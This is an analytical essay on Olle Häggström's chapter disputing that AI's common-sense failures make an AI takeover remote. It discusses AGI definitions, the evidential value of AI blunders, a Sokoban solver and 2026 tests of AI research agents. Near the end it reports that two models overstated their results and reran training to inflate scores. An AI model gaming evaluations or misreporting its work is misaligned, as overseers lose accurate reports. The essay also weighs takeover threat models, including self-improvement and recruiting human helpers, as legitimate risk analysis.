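# Häggström on common sense and the danger of AI

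## Two arguments from common sense, and which one the chapter answers

Some people worry that artificial intelligence (AI) might one day take control of the world from humans. Those who use the common sense argument reply that AI systems make blunders hardly any person would make, and that machines so short of common sense pose no such threat. In the six-page book chapter *Artificial General Intelligence and the Common Sense Argument*, Olle Häggström (2022) tries to show that this conclusion does not follow.

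Häggström is a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. According to Chalmers' profile page *Olle Häggström*, he did most of his research in probability theory before turning to existential risk (threats to the survival of humanity) and AI safety. In the introduction to his newsletter, he writes that he had enjoyed proving obscure theorems but changed fields in mid-career to do something that mattered more clearly to the real world.

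The chapter's title can mislead because it fits two different arguments. The chapter attacks the argument from missing common sense, and its abstract refers to the *lack* of common sense in present-day systems. The other could be called the argument from sufficient common sense. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore made it in 2014, when he argued that a truly intelligent machine would have too much sense to do something monstrous merely because its instructions, read literally, called for it. The chapter does not answer Loosemore, and he does not appear in the 22 references in the version Häggström put online. Häggström replies to Loosemore's line of thought in other writings.

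Häggström (2021) posted the text on his blog, *Häggström hävdar*, on 6 July 2021. According to PT-AI's *Conference Programme* (2021), he gave the talk on the morning of 27 September, in the ethics track of the conference in Gothenburg. Springer published the chapter in 2022, on pages 155 to 160 of the conference volume, *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence 2021*. The argument described here comes from the July 2021 text. The printed chapter's abstract has the same target and diagnosis.

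Häggström wrote the chapter more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and he called the timing of human-level AI highly uncertain. By his own account, he began to take timelines of years rather than decades seriously only in early 2023. In the chapter, he argues that one popular reason for thinking the danger remote is a bad one. He does not predict that human-level AI is close, so someone with very long timelines could accept his argument.

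### The terms

Narrow AI, such as a chess program, is competent only in a limited range of tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), in Häggström's use, is AI with the flexibility and the full range of human cognitive abilities. This is a demanding standard, since a system with one conspicuous gap does not meet it, however good it is at everything else. Some use the term less strictly. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on a commentary in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, who think present AI already counts as generally intelligent. They would judge machines as we judge other people, from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, and they point out that we ask for much less evidence of intelligence from people.

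Superintelligence goes further. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. One route to it that researchers take seriously is repeated self-improvement. An AI that is good at building AI builds a better one, which is even better at building AI, and human engineers do less and less of the work. The mathematician I. J. Good described this idea in the 1960s, and a fast version of the process is usually called an "intelligence explosion".

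Common sense itself is harder to define. Roughly, it is the everyday knowledge and judgement that people take for granted. But Bauer (2024), in *AI with Common Sense*, distinguishes eight concepts of it and notes that somebody credited a computer program with common sense as early as 1958. Häggström thinks people tend to use the term for whatever humans still do better than AI at the time. Much of his case against the argument from missing common sense depends on this remark.

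### The argument from missing common sense

Häggström does not number its steps, but the reasoning he describes comes to this:

1. Present AI systems fail at things that people find obvious, so they lack common sense.
2. AGI requires common sense, and nobody is close to knowing how to build it in, so AGI is a long way off (or will never come).
3. An AI could take control from humans only once AGI exists.
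4. Therefore an AI takeover need not concern us, at least not now.

Häggström cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the *Financial Times* journalist Richard Waters as people who reason along the lines of the first two steps. He says the conclusion is sometimes explicit but often only implied. Hardly anyone states the claim that AGI must come first. Häggström finds it in a picture that he thinks the literature on AI risk has itself encouraged through its heavy focus on AGI. In this picture, engineers give a machine the many competences that make up common sense, one after another. The machine must have all of them before it can enter the spiral of self-improvement, become superintelligent and acquire the power to take over. If things had to happen in that order, each missing competence would be reassuring.

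His example of the kind of failure people have in mind comes from Scottish football. The pandemic had closed the stadiums, and Inverness Caledonian Thistle had begun to stream its home matches. Gizmodo's *AI camera mistakenly tracks referee's bald head instead* reports that the club replaced its camera operators with an automatic Pixellot system that uses AI to find the ball and keep it in the middle of the picture. During the match against Ayr United, which Digital Trends' *A.I. fail as robot TV camera follows bald head* dates to 24 October 2020, the camera followed a linesman's bald head, apparently because it was bright and round enough to pass for a ball. A YouTuber cut the results into a highlight reel, and the story went viral.

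The clip is weak evidence about AGI because it shows a single failure by one narrow system, and most AI research has nothing to do with tracking balls. Gizmodo reports Pixellot's own figure of more than 500,000 sporting events broadcast with its cameras, which suggests that they usually do find the ball. The clip is persuasive because a human operator would not make this mistake. A human knows what a football match is and would not film a man walking up and down the touchline because his head was shiny, but the camera seems to have had nothing to go on except what a ball looks like.

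The argument continued after the systems improved. In Lund University's *AI lacks common sense*, published after ChatGPT arrived, the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors says that even two-year-olds can think in terms of cause and effect, but artificial systems cannot. The article names Häggström among the researchers on the other side.

The argument from missing common sense concludes only that we need not worry about an AI takeover. A machine without common sense can still do plenty of damage through its stupidity, and many critics of AI worry about that. In *The overlooked divide in the AI debate* (July 2026), Häggström distinguishes two groups of critics. The first group thinks AI is dangerous because it is not intelligent enough, and talks about biased loan decisions or invented facts. The second, which includes Häggström, thinks AI is dangerous because it is rapidly becoming too intelligent.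 Someone in the first group can accept every step of the argument and still want strict regulation.

### The argument from sufficient common sense

The other argument starts from a superintelligence, which would not confuse a head with a ball. Suppose somebody tells it to make people happy. The psychologist Gary Marcus suggested in the *New Yorker* in 2012 that an all-powerful computer tasked with maximizing human pleasure might put us all on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. Luke Muehlhauser, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a variant in which the machine rewires human brains so that people are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Both men meant these stories as warnings that a machine could do what we asked without giving us what we wanted.

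Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, thinks the stories are incoherent. If a person seriously proposed to make humanity happy by bottling it, he observes, we would doubt that person's sanity, so it is odd to call a machine superintelligent for having the same idea. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had made a similar complaint in 2006 about a scenario in which an AI fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces: the AI has to be clever enough to control a galaxy and yet unable to tell a smiley from a human face. In premise form:

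1. A superintelligent AI greatly exceeds humans in virtually all cognitive domains of interest, and working out what people mean is one of these.
2. So it would understand that the people who told it to make them happy did not mean a dopamine drip.
3. A machine that understood this would not act on the literal reading.
4. Therefore a superintelligent AI would not cause a catastrophe by pursuing a badly stated goal literally.

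The steps about understanding are hard to deny, given what "superintelligent" means. Nearly all the disagreement is about the step from understanding to action. Loosemore says this step needs no assumption about the machine's values or morals. He argues from consistency that a machine that knows its own reasoning is fallible could not coherently dismiss its makers' protest that it had made a mistake.

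Even if the argument works, it covers only harm from clumsy instructions. A machine whose only safeguard is understanding what people mean would not resist someone who clearly asks for something terrible.

Confusing the two arguments does most harm here, because both debates use the phrase "common sense", but in nearly opposite ways. Loosemore quotes two of his opponents, Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, who warn of an immensely powerful machine that acts "in ways that violate what feels like 'common sense' to humans". Häggström's opponents take such violations as a sign that a machine is weak. Loosemore himself doesn't rely on machines staying weak. Two years before the *Maverick Nanny* paper, he and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote "Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable".

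### The two together

Häggström's text does not combine the two arguments, and neither does Loosemore's paper. But a sceptic about AI risk could, and would then have a dilemma to put to people who worry:

1. Any future AI will either lack common sense or have it.
2. If it lacks common sense, it will be too weak to take control from humans.
3. If it has common sense, it will be too sensible to pursue a badly stated goal to the point of catastrophe.
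4. Therefore no future AI will bring about that kind of catastrophe.

The two arguments are stronger together than either is alone. A sceptic who has to admit that AI is becoming powerful can still claim that powerful AI will be sensible. The chapter addresses only the argument from missing common sense, and refuting that argument would not refute this claim.

The weak point is the opening premise, which is a truism only if "common sense" means the same thing throughout, and it does not. The camera lacked competence, the knowledge of how the world works that would have kept it following the ball. The common sense that should keep a superintelligence away from the dopamine drip is an understanding of other people's intentions and a willingness to be guided by them. A machine might have much of the competence and none of the willingness, and it would then fit neither half of the dilemma. Competence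 also has separate parts. An AI might have the parts that bring power but lack others that any child has, and then there is no yes-or-no answer to whether it "has common sense".

The closest published argument to the dilemma is an objection that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon made in 2021, in a paper with "have it both ways" in its title. They observe that the standard case for existential risk needs two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. In their view, the first premise concerns general intelligence, which includes the ability to reason about ethics, while the second concerns only instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one has. A machine with general intelligence would reflect on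 a foolish goal and, knowing what is right, drop it. Loosemore's argument relies instead on the machine knowing what we meant.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a machine considering a change of goal would judge the change by the goal it already has. The draft is dated 14 September 2021, thirteen days before his conference talk in Gothenburg. Müller helped organize that conference and later edited the volume containing Häggström's chapter, and Cannon was the next speaker in the same track. Häggström was clearly working on both lines of thought that summer. He kept them in separate papers, which is partly why someone who reads only the chapter can think he overlooked one.

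Five years later, Häggström brought something like the two halves of the dilemma together in *How humanity could survive the AI crisis* (May 2026). He lists three ways in which the present race to build ever stronger AI might not end in disaster. A technical obstacle might halt progress before AI can overpower us. Alignment, the problem of giving AI goals in line with human values, might turn out to be easy, or even solve itself. Or governments might stop the race. The technical obstacle is a broader version of "too weak" and easy alignment is a broader version of "too sensible", since neither has to involve common sense. He finds both plausible enough to take seriously, but he does not have enough faith in either to bet the future of humanity on it. He asks opponents of a halt to say how probable they think each is, and why.

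## Do common sense failures show that AGI is far away?

The argument from missing common sense depends on the claim that AI's blunders show AGI is far away. Häggström cites Brooks and Pinker for this claim, and Gärdenfors defended a similar view in 2024. But all three rely less on the blunders than Häggström's short summary suggests.

Brooks (2017) comes closest. In an essay about seven mistakes people make when they predict the future of AI, he writes that AGI research mostly seems stuck on problems of reasoning and common sense that are at least fifty years old. He thinks AGI is possible in principle but much further off than many pundits suppose. He also describes software that could label a photo "people playing Frisbee in a park" but had no idea what a person was, or whether anyone could eat a Frisbee. A human who can label the photo can answer such questions, so we wrongly credit the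 machine with the same general competence. This example is a reason not to read too much into a success, but it doesn't show how far away AGI is. His point about the fifty years is more relevant, because it concerns the rate of progress. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, Brooks says that his predictions in expert surveys are usually ten or twenty times longer than those of the next most pessimistic person.

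In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker calls each AI system of the time an idiot savant and gives more examples of blunders, such as a program that captioned an impending plane crash as an airplane parked on the tarmac. He complains that hype has made people think AGI is just around the corner, but he gives no date himself. His main objection is that the concept of AGI is "barely coherent", since he sees intelligence as a collection of gadgets for particular problems, and someone who believes that should not have a timeline for AGI at all.

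In *Why AI won't take over the world*, Gärdenfors (2024) names Nick Bostrom, Max Tegmark and Häggström as researchers who claim that AI will soon develop into AGI. He is reviewing a book by the AI researcher Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith, who think there is an obstacle in principle to AGI. They argue that human intelligence arises from the brain's interaction with the body, other people and the surrounding world, and that no mathematical model can capture a system that complex. The trouble AI has with irony, or with keeping track of a conversation, only illustrates this. If the argument from complexity worked, AGI would be impossible however few blunders AI made. Gärdenfors concedes that Landgrebe and Smith cannot prove one of the argument's main premises, about how most natural systems behave over time. In the Lund University article, he relies more on AI's failures, saying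 that a two-year-old understands why one person is waving and another is swatting at a fly, while AI registers only two hand movements.

### The argument from definition

Häggström's first reply takes up two sentences of his text. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. AGI has the full range of human cognitive abilities.
2. So until AGI exists, every AI system will be worse than humans at something.
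3. People tend to call whatever humans still do better "common sense".
4. So people will be able to point to failures of common sense right up to the day AGI arrives.
5. If such failures are there to be found on every day before AGI, finding one does not show that AGI is far away.

I think the reasoning is good, but it depends on more than the definition.

The definition of AGI guarantees that people will be better than AI at something until AGI arrives, but the advantage need not be striking. Just before AGI, the last thing people do better might be guessing a stranger's age from their handwriting, and failing at that wouldn't be embarrassing. AI will keep failing in embarrassing ways until then only if it develops unevenly, with gaps in tasks people find easy. It has developed that way so far, but the definition doesn't guarantee it.

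Häggström credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, with a similar observation. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* lists three reasons that heads of AI labs and others gave for thinking AGI was decades away. They did not know how to build it, they found even present-day results very hard to achieve, and they saw in their daily work how stupid the systems still were. Yudkowsky expects all of this to remain true until very shortly before AGI arrives. He notes that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before they flew, and that Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky also expects the work to keep feeling hard, because labs pay their engineers to do what is still hard. And researchers who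 won't believe AGI is close until an AI seems smart in every way that still feels magical won't believe it until AGI exists.

The stories about Wright and Fermi are anecdotes too, and Yudkowsky picked them because both men were wrong. He grants that other people said "fifty years" and were right, but he argues that not knowing how to do something feels the same whether it is close or fifty years away.

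Häggström (2017), in *On Tegmark's Life 3.0*, applied this to the consensus that superhuman AI would not arrive within the next few years. He shared that view at the time but found the usual evidence for it unconvincing. A few days earlier he had used the same point against the computer scientist Peter Bentley, who had sat with him on a panel at the European Parliament in Brussels on 19 October 2017, where Pinker was the main speaker. By Häggström's account, Bentley was sure there would be no breakthrough to superintelligent AGI. In Bentley's experience, each new algorithm solves one specific problem and then runs into diminishing returns, and the next problem takes another round of hard work.

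Häggström answered in a footnote on his blog after the debate. He wrote that the human brain shows that more open-ended algorithms exist, and that developers could expect to find their work just as hard five years or one year before a breakthrough. This is Yudkowsky's point about difficulty, which has the same form as the one about common sense. Häggström openly disliked Bentley's conduct on the panel, so his summary may not be the most generous one. He lists four arguments that Pinker made that day, and AI's lack of common sense is not among them.

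### Anecdotes and measurements

An observation favors one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first than under the second. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the observation's probabilities under the two hypotheses.

To take an example with invented numbers, suppose that AGI is either 2 or 50 years away, and that somebody gives the 2-year hypothesis a 20% chance, which is odds of 1 to 4. A striking failure is almost certain to exist somewhere in either case, so its probability might be 0.99 if AGI is 2 years away and 1.00 if it is 50 years away. Seeing such a failure then lowers the odds from 0.25 to 0.2475, and the chance of the 2-year hypothesis from 20% to 19.8%. The score on a fixed test of everyday questions would be stronger evidence, because we would expect AI to do better on it 2 years before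 AGI than 50 years before.

| Observation | Probability if AGI is 2 years away | Probability if AGI is 50 years away | Ratio | Chance of "2 years" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A striking failure exists | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 19.8% |
| The best AI fails 25–35% of the test | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 5.9% |
| The best AI fails under 5% of the test | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 | 60% |

So Häggström's reply works against anecdotes but not against measurements. A failure is an anecdote here because of how people came across it, not because it is a single case. Suppose the best AI would fail 2% of everyday questions if AGI were 2 years away and 30% if it were 50 years away. If somebody picks one question at random in advance and the AI gets it wrong, that single failure favours the distant date by 15 to 1. But people heard about the match with the bald linesman because the camera went wrong, not because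 somebody had picked that match in advance.

Brooks's claim of fifty years without progress is a rough measurement, so the argument from definition does not answer it. Yudkowsky would object to the table from the other side. He points out that nobody has watched a thousand Earths develop AGI, so nobody knows which achievements reliably come ten years before it. This is a fair objection to any particular ratio in the table, but it does not imply that the ratios equal one, and people who disagree about them can at least say what they expect to see.

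Yudkowsky once asked a panel of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, he got two answers. One was a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. The other was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where working out what a pronoun refers to requires everyday knowledge. The best result at the time was between 50 and 60%, and within months researchers had reached about 70%.

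### What recent tests found

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tracks their progress with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 METR reported that the best model it had tested had a horizon of about an hour, and that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The tasks are mostly software tasks, and a model that succeeds half the time can still make many silly mistakes. But AI has closed the gap that Brooks described in 2017, when he wrote that no program understood a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class.

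People don't always outperform AI at everyday perception either. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, people got 87.2% of questions right about relations such as which object is closer to another, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 94.2% right. On questions about what counts as near, people scored 71.3% and the model 85.6%. The people and the models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is only rough. People did worst, at 54%, on depth-order questions where a movement had changed the right answer. Every mistake they made on these was the answer that had been right before the movement. If an AI had made that mistake, somebody would have attributed it to a lack of common sense.

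*CogGym* (2026) supports the opposite conclusion. It compares models' judgements with those people gave in published cognitive experiments, and every frontier model remains far below the human ceiling. The models are too confident, and their answers vary less than people's graded responses. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tend to fail on the same experiments, which suggests a shared limitation rather than one company's oversight. This is weaker evidence about competence than a test with right answers would provide, because a judgement can differ from the human one without being mistaken.

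### How strict a definition?

Because the results are so uneven, the date of AGI depends heavily on how one defines it. Helen Toner points out in *The term AGI is almost useless* that if AI had improved smoothly, the various definitions might all have been met at about the same time. Instead, some serious people say AGI has arrived and others say it is a decade or more away.

Häggström's reply, as he words it, works only if AGI is defined strictly enough that its arrival ends the failures. Gärdenfors quotes such a definition from Häggström's 2021 book *Tänkande maskiner* ("Thinking Machines"), by which AGI has "all the abilities that underlie human intelligence". Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, in the *Nature* commentary that Daily Nous discusses, instead start by defining it as a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", and add that any exact threshold is arbitrary.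 They think present AI meets this definition, and that its blunders no more disqualify it than false memories and perceptual illusions disqualify people.

On that definition, a system can make common sense mistakes and still be AGI, so people can go on pointing to failures long after AGI has arrived. This doesn't help the sceptic, because it means a failure doesn't even show that AGI is absent, let alone far away.

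In the discussion at Daily Nous, Daniel Story objected that the commentary defines AGI by comparison with humans and then dismisses the demand for motor control as anthropocentric bias. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that a big enough look-up table could give all the right answers without any intelligence, so it matters how a system arrives at them. If Maudlin is right, an odd blunder can be a clue to how the system works. Brooks used the Frisbee photo in much this way. The argument from definition has no bearing on what a particular failure might reveal, because it concerns only the fact that failures exist.

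In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) doubt that humans are truly general, and they consider AGI, even in its most coherent form, a flawed concept for describing the future of AI. The strict definition has the odd consequence that one stubborn weakness in visual perception could postpone AGI for decades while AI overtook people at nearly everything else. Sceptics would then be right that AGI was far away, but this would be reassuring only if AI had to become AGI before it could be dangerous. Häggström's more important reply is that AI may be dangerous without becoming AGI.

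## Could AI become dangerous without common sense?

In the reply he considers more important, Häggström leaves open when AGI will arrive and asks whether AI could take over before then. He starts by noting that AI is better than people at chess, while in 2021 people were better at following a football. A sceptic can cite the bald linesman as evidence that AI lacks common sense, but by the same logic an AI could cite chess as evidence that humans lack it.

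The comparison is a little unfair to the sceptic. People need common sense all day long and can live happily without chess. But humans have stayed in charge of the world for decades while losing to chess programs, so one side can clearly hold power without leading in everything. Häggström therefore wants to replace the question of when AI will lead in all abilities with the question of which abilities an AI would need to seize power. His reasoning comes to this:

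1. Taking power from humans requires a certain range of abilities.
2. That range need not include everything humans can do.
3. So an AI could have all the abilities it needed and still fail at things people find obvious.
4. Such an AI would not be AGI, so the absence of AGI does not show that a takeover is far off.

If AGI means having the full range of human abilities, premise 2 is hard to deny, because overthrowing a government doesn't require being able to fold laundry. In the abstract of the printed chapter, Häggström calls the assumption that AGI must come first "unwarranted", and on this definition he is right.

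But the premise is easy to accept because it claims only that a takeover could do without some human abilities, whether a few or most of them. A sceptic can give up the claim that AGI must come first and argue instead that taking power requires most of what people call common sense, above all an understanding of how people will react. This position is much stronger, and the simple reply about AGI does not address it.

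### Which abilities would be enough?

One of Häggström's two main candidates is the ability to build advanced AI. He thinks this is probably a key competence and asks what it involves, but does not pursue the question. The research group Epoch AI has since made a first attempt at an answer. It divides the research work of a leading AI company into over sixty tasks, and few people would expect filming football to be one of them. It rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

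Self-improvement is a problem for the sceptic even if an AI would need common sense to take over the world. Suppose that building better AI doesn't require common sense. Then a system with embarrassing gaps could build a successor with fewer gaps, which could build another, until one had everything a takeover requires. AGI might well come before the takeover, as the sceptic says, but there might be very little time between the last embarrassing failure and the takeover. So Häggström could be right that self-improvement might take off without AGI even if he is wrong that an AI could seize power without common sense.

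The other candidate is language, because people control the world largely by talking and writing. When Häggström wrote, the latest striking example was OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which did better than GPT-2 because it was much bigger, not because it used a new method. Nobody knew how far such growth could go. Häggström thought it legitimate to ask whether just making language models bigger might be the crucial step towards an AI that is better than humans at controlling the world.

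The agents that AI companies now use in their research grew out of those language models, so his two candidates were less separate than they looked. But the companies also trained the models by trial and error on tasks such as programming, in addition to making them bigger, so we can't tell from this history whether size alone would have been enough.

Language would also let an AI get people to do what it cannot do itself. A head of state who cannot fly a plane commands people who can, and an AI that mistakes heads for balls could ask or pay somebody to look. It would still need common sense about people to persuade its helpers, check their work and keep them from turning against it.

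Häggström would like writers on AI risk to focus less on AGI, and he welcomes an alternative in Andrew Critch and David Krueger's 2020 research agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. The agenda almost entirely replaces AGI with other notions, such as prepotent AI. Häggström explains this as AI whose deployment would transform the world at least as much as humanity has and which humans could not stop. The definition concerns effects, not abilities, so a prepotent AI might still do worse than a child at some everyday task. It doesn't mention goals either, and why an AI might have harmful ones is a separate question.

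The drawback of defining prepotence by an AI's effects is that those effects appear late. Researchers can test a system for a particular ability before it is deployed, but they can't safely test whether humans could stop it. So people who adopt the concept still have to work out which abilities would make an AI prepotent.

### The Sokoban example

Häggström argues that an AI could take over the world without first mastering common sense, though some readers will find this hard to believe. He says that AI succeeds without common sense all the time on a smaller scale, and gives the example of Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes around a warehouse.

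*AI planning in the imagination* (2023) sets out the rules. The warehouse is a grid, and the player has to get every box onto a storage square. The player moves horizontally or vertically and can push a box if the square beyond it is empty. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing a box to the left requires standing on its right.

Suppose a box is in a corner, with walls to its right and above it. The player can't stand to the right of the box to push it left, or above it to push it down, and the walls stop it from moving right or up. The box will stay there for the rest of the game, so the player has lost unless the corner is a storage square.

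Häggström has in mind the solver from Feng, Gomes and Selman (2021), *A Novel Automated Curriculum Strategy to Solve Hard Sokoban Planning Instances*. It combines a neural network, which suggests pushes and estimates how far away the solution is, with a search that tries out sequences of pushes before making them. The researchers used 3,362 puzzles, including 225 that none of four specialized programs had solved within ten minutes. They made easier versions of the hard puzzles by removing some boxes, and let the system practise mainly on versions it could only just solve.

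The final system solved 179 of the 225 hard puzzles, or 80%, while the simplest version of the researchers' method solved 30. One of the 179 had a 210-step solution, and the researchers estimated that a top specialized program would have needed 682 days to solve it.

Häggström calls the solver's abilities superhuman and says it apparently never learned that a box in a corner is stuck, which every human player quickly picks up. Both points depend heavily on what Bart Selman, one of the solver's three creators, said on a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Bart Selman on the Promises and Perils of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Selman called the solver superhuman, but the published experiments compare it with other programs, not with people. He also said that the network "never conceptualized the notion of a corner". According to him, it learned to avoid a particular corner only after a box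 had got stuck there, and it would still push a box into any other corner. Selman added that his students refused to believe this until they saw it in experiments.

The published papers do not settle the matter. In *Solving Hard AI Planning Instances Using Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Feng, Gomes and Selman (2020) give the corner rule as an example of the kind of knowledge their training method can discover and generalize. This sounds like the opposite of what Selman said a year later.

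The two statements may be compatible, though. In the 2020 experiments, the researchers trained on one maze at a time, varying only the boxes and storage squares. A network could learn to avoid each corner of that maze without learning about corners in general. But neither paper reports a test with unfamiliar corners, and Selman did not say which network he was describing. So the claim about corners rests on one researcher's account of unpublished experiments. The account is credible because he was describing a weakness in his own system, but Häggström was right to qualify the claim with "apparently".

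The 2020 paper contains a better example, because the researchers measured it. They began with versions of a 16-box puzzle that had only two boxes and added more as the network improved. By the end, the network could solve the full puzzle, which the specialized program they compared it with could not. But as it got better at the harder versions, it got worse at the easier ones. As Feng and colleagues remark, a chess player who becomes a grandmaster doesn't start losing to beginners. So even if the story about corners is wrong, Häggström's general point holds that a system can be excellent at a hard task and strangely bad at a simpler version of it.

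### From the warehouse to the world

Sokoban differs greatly from politics. The rules never change, the player can see the whole board, and nothing moves unless the player moves it. The solver could also practise freely. Feng and colleagues generated 10,000 easier versions of each hard puzzle, and a failed attempt used only computing time. An AI trying to take power would have to act without a chance to rehearse, among people who respond to what it does. If they noticed a clumsy first attempt, they might shut the system down.

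Gaps in common sense also matter more when an AI has opponents. A Sokoban solver may never need to enter a part of the maze it hasn't learned about, but a person who discovered such a blind spot in a hostile AI would deliberately steer it there. People have blind spots too, which swindlers exploit, so a gap would not automatically make the AI lose. Still, we can learn little from success at Sokoban about how much common sense an AI could do without when somebody is trying to stop it.

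Häggström sees little cause for concern in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, because he doubts that skill at two-player games with full information is the most significant part of intelligence. The Sokoban solver is a modified version of AlphaZero, and Sokoban is simpler in one way because it has no opponent.

On the podcast, Selman predicted that a superintelligence would far outperform people in mathematics, science and games, but he suspected that a superintelligent politician would not win every debate and might find income inequality as hard a problem as humans do. This is a reason to doubt that intelligence turns easily into political power, but not a strong one, because human rulers don't win every debate either.

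Häggström ends the example by saying that "No clear argument has been given" for why efficient problem-solving without common sense would be impossible at a bigger task, such as taking over the world. This is a fair answer to people who say it is impossible, since they should support their claim. But the lack of an argument against a possibility is not evidence for it. Nobody had given a clear argument that the Sokoban solver could not run a real warehouse company, and it would have been odd to conclude from that that it could.

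Inferring from Sokoban that AI could take over without common sense requires a reason to think that a takeover is like Sokoban in whatever makes common sense unnecessary there, and Häggström doesn't give one. He doesn't need to for the purposes of the chapter, because he says only that AGI *may* not be necessary. Still, a sceptic who thinks a takeover without common sense is possible but very improbable can accept everything he says about Sokoban. He would need evidence about what AI can do in messier tasks to change that sceptic's mind, and there was little of it in 2021.

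### AI research in 2026

AI's abilities have since become even more uneven. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Yet the leading models still make simple visual mistakes, which account for most of their wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, a test of questions that people find easy. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) call such models "jagged" because they perform like experts on many hard tasks but fail at others that are simple for most people.

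So AI did not have to acquire everyday competences before it could do things that almost no human can. But mathematics resembles Sokoban in that the rules are fixed, there is no opponent, and a computer can often check the result. AI research is a better test because it is messier and because self-improvement depends on it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is about how much AI agents speed up the company's own research. In October, the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would have taken a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a trained model. OpenAI says that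 humans are still central to AI development.

The 46% is a share of *delegated* tasks, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and researchers presumably delegate what they think an agent has a chance of doing. So it doesn't mean that AI can do 46% of AI research. The figure can also hide progress, because researchers who trust their agents more will give them harder tasks. Agents can do some longer tasks too. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found time horizons of up to 27 hours on work with checkable answers.

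*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, which Epoch AI ran to find out whether an AI could carry out a whole research project, from the first idea to the analysis of the results. The AI had to invent a new training method for language models that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent method invented by humans, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It tested two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and neither had seen the paper that introduced the human method. Each got 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics processors and no internet access.

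Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after Owen and Bye adjusted for how much it slowed training. Even this small improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Newer models had probably seen the human paper in their training data but still failed to match its result, so the problem was making a known idea work as well as coming up with one.

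Both Sol and Fable 5 reported their work as having gone better than it did. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score, which Fable 5 described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The camera in Inverness apparently could not tell a head from a ball, but these models recognized that the reruns would inflate their scores and went ahead anyway, so more knowledge would not obviously have helped them.

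The test is limited because it covers only one invention, which had worked well enough to publish. Human researchers also have many ideas that fail, and few researchers could match a chosen recent success on demand. But an AI that was about to take over AI research from humans ought to do better than 15%.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see such results as part of a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. Most tests of progress towards self-improvement use the first kind, so rapid progress on them can give a false impression of how close self-improvement is. In the two case studies behind AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents wrote papers on research questions, and expert reviewers rejected the papers. Ordinary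 office work can also be difficult for AI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organization's standard for an employee.

Such a gap may exist partly because research lacks the quick feedback that let the Sokoban solver learn. A program can check at once whether every box is on a storage square, but nobody has an equally quick and reliable way to check whether a research question was worth asking. This can't be the whole explanation, since Owen and Bye's task had measurable scores and the models still failed to find a good new method.

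The chasm matters for Häggström's argument because taking power from humans looks like an extremely open-ended task. The chasm would protect us less if AI could improve itself mainly through work that is easy to check, such as making code faster or getting a model to predict text better. A system might then improve itself considerably through verifiable tasks alone, and one of its successors might be good at open-ended ones. People who disagree about self-improvement could usefully ask how much AI research is easy to check.

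Kapoor and his co-authors also argue that the speed of human and organizational change, more than AI's abilities, will limit how fast AI transforms society. Even if AI finds new drugs quickly, for example, clinical trials still take years. They object to the view that a superintelligence would easily overcome such obstacles. Their argument is a good reason to expect AI's ordinary effects to lag behind its abilities. It is less reassuring about a takeover, because an AI seizing power would not wait for regulatory approval, though it would still need factories, electricity and people who did what it wanted.

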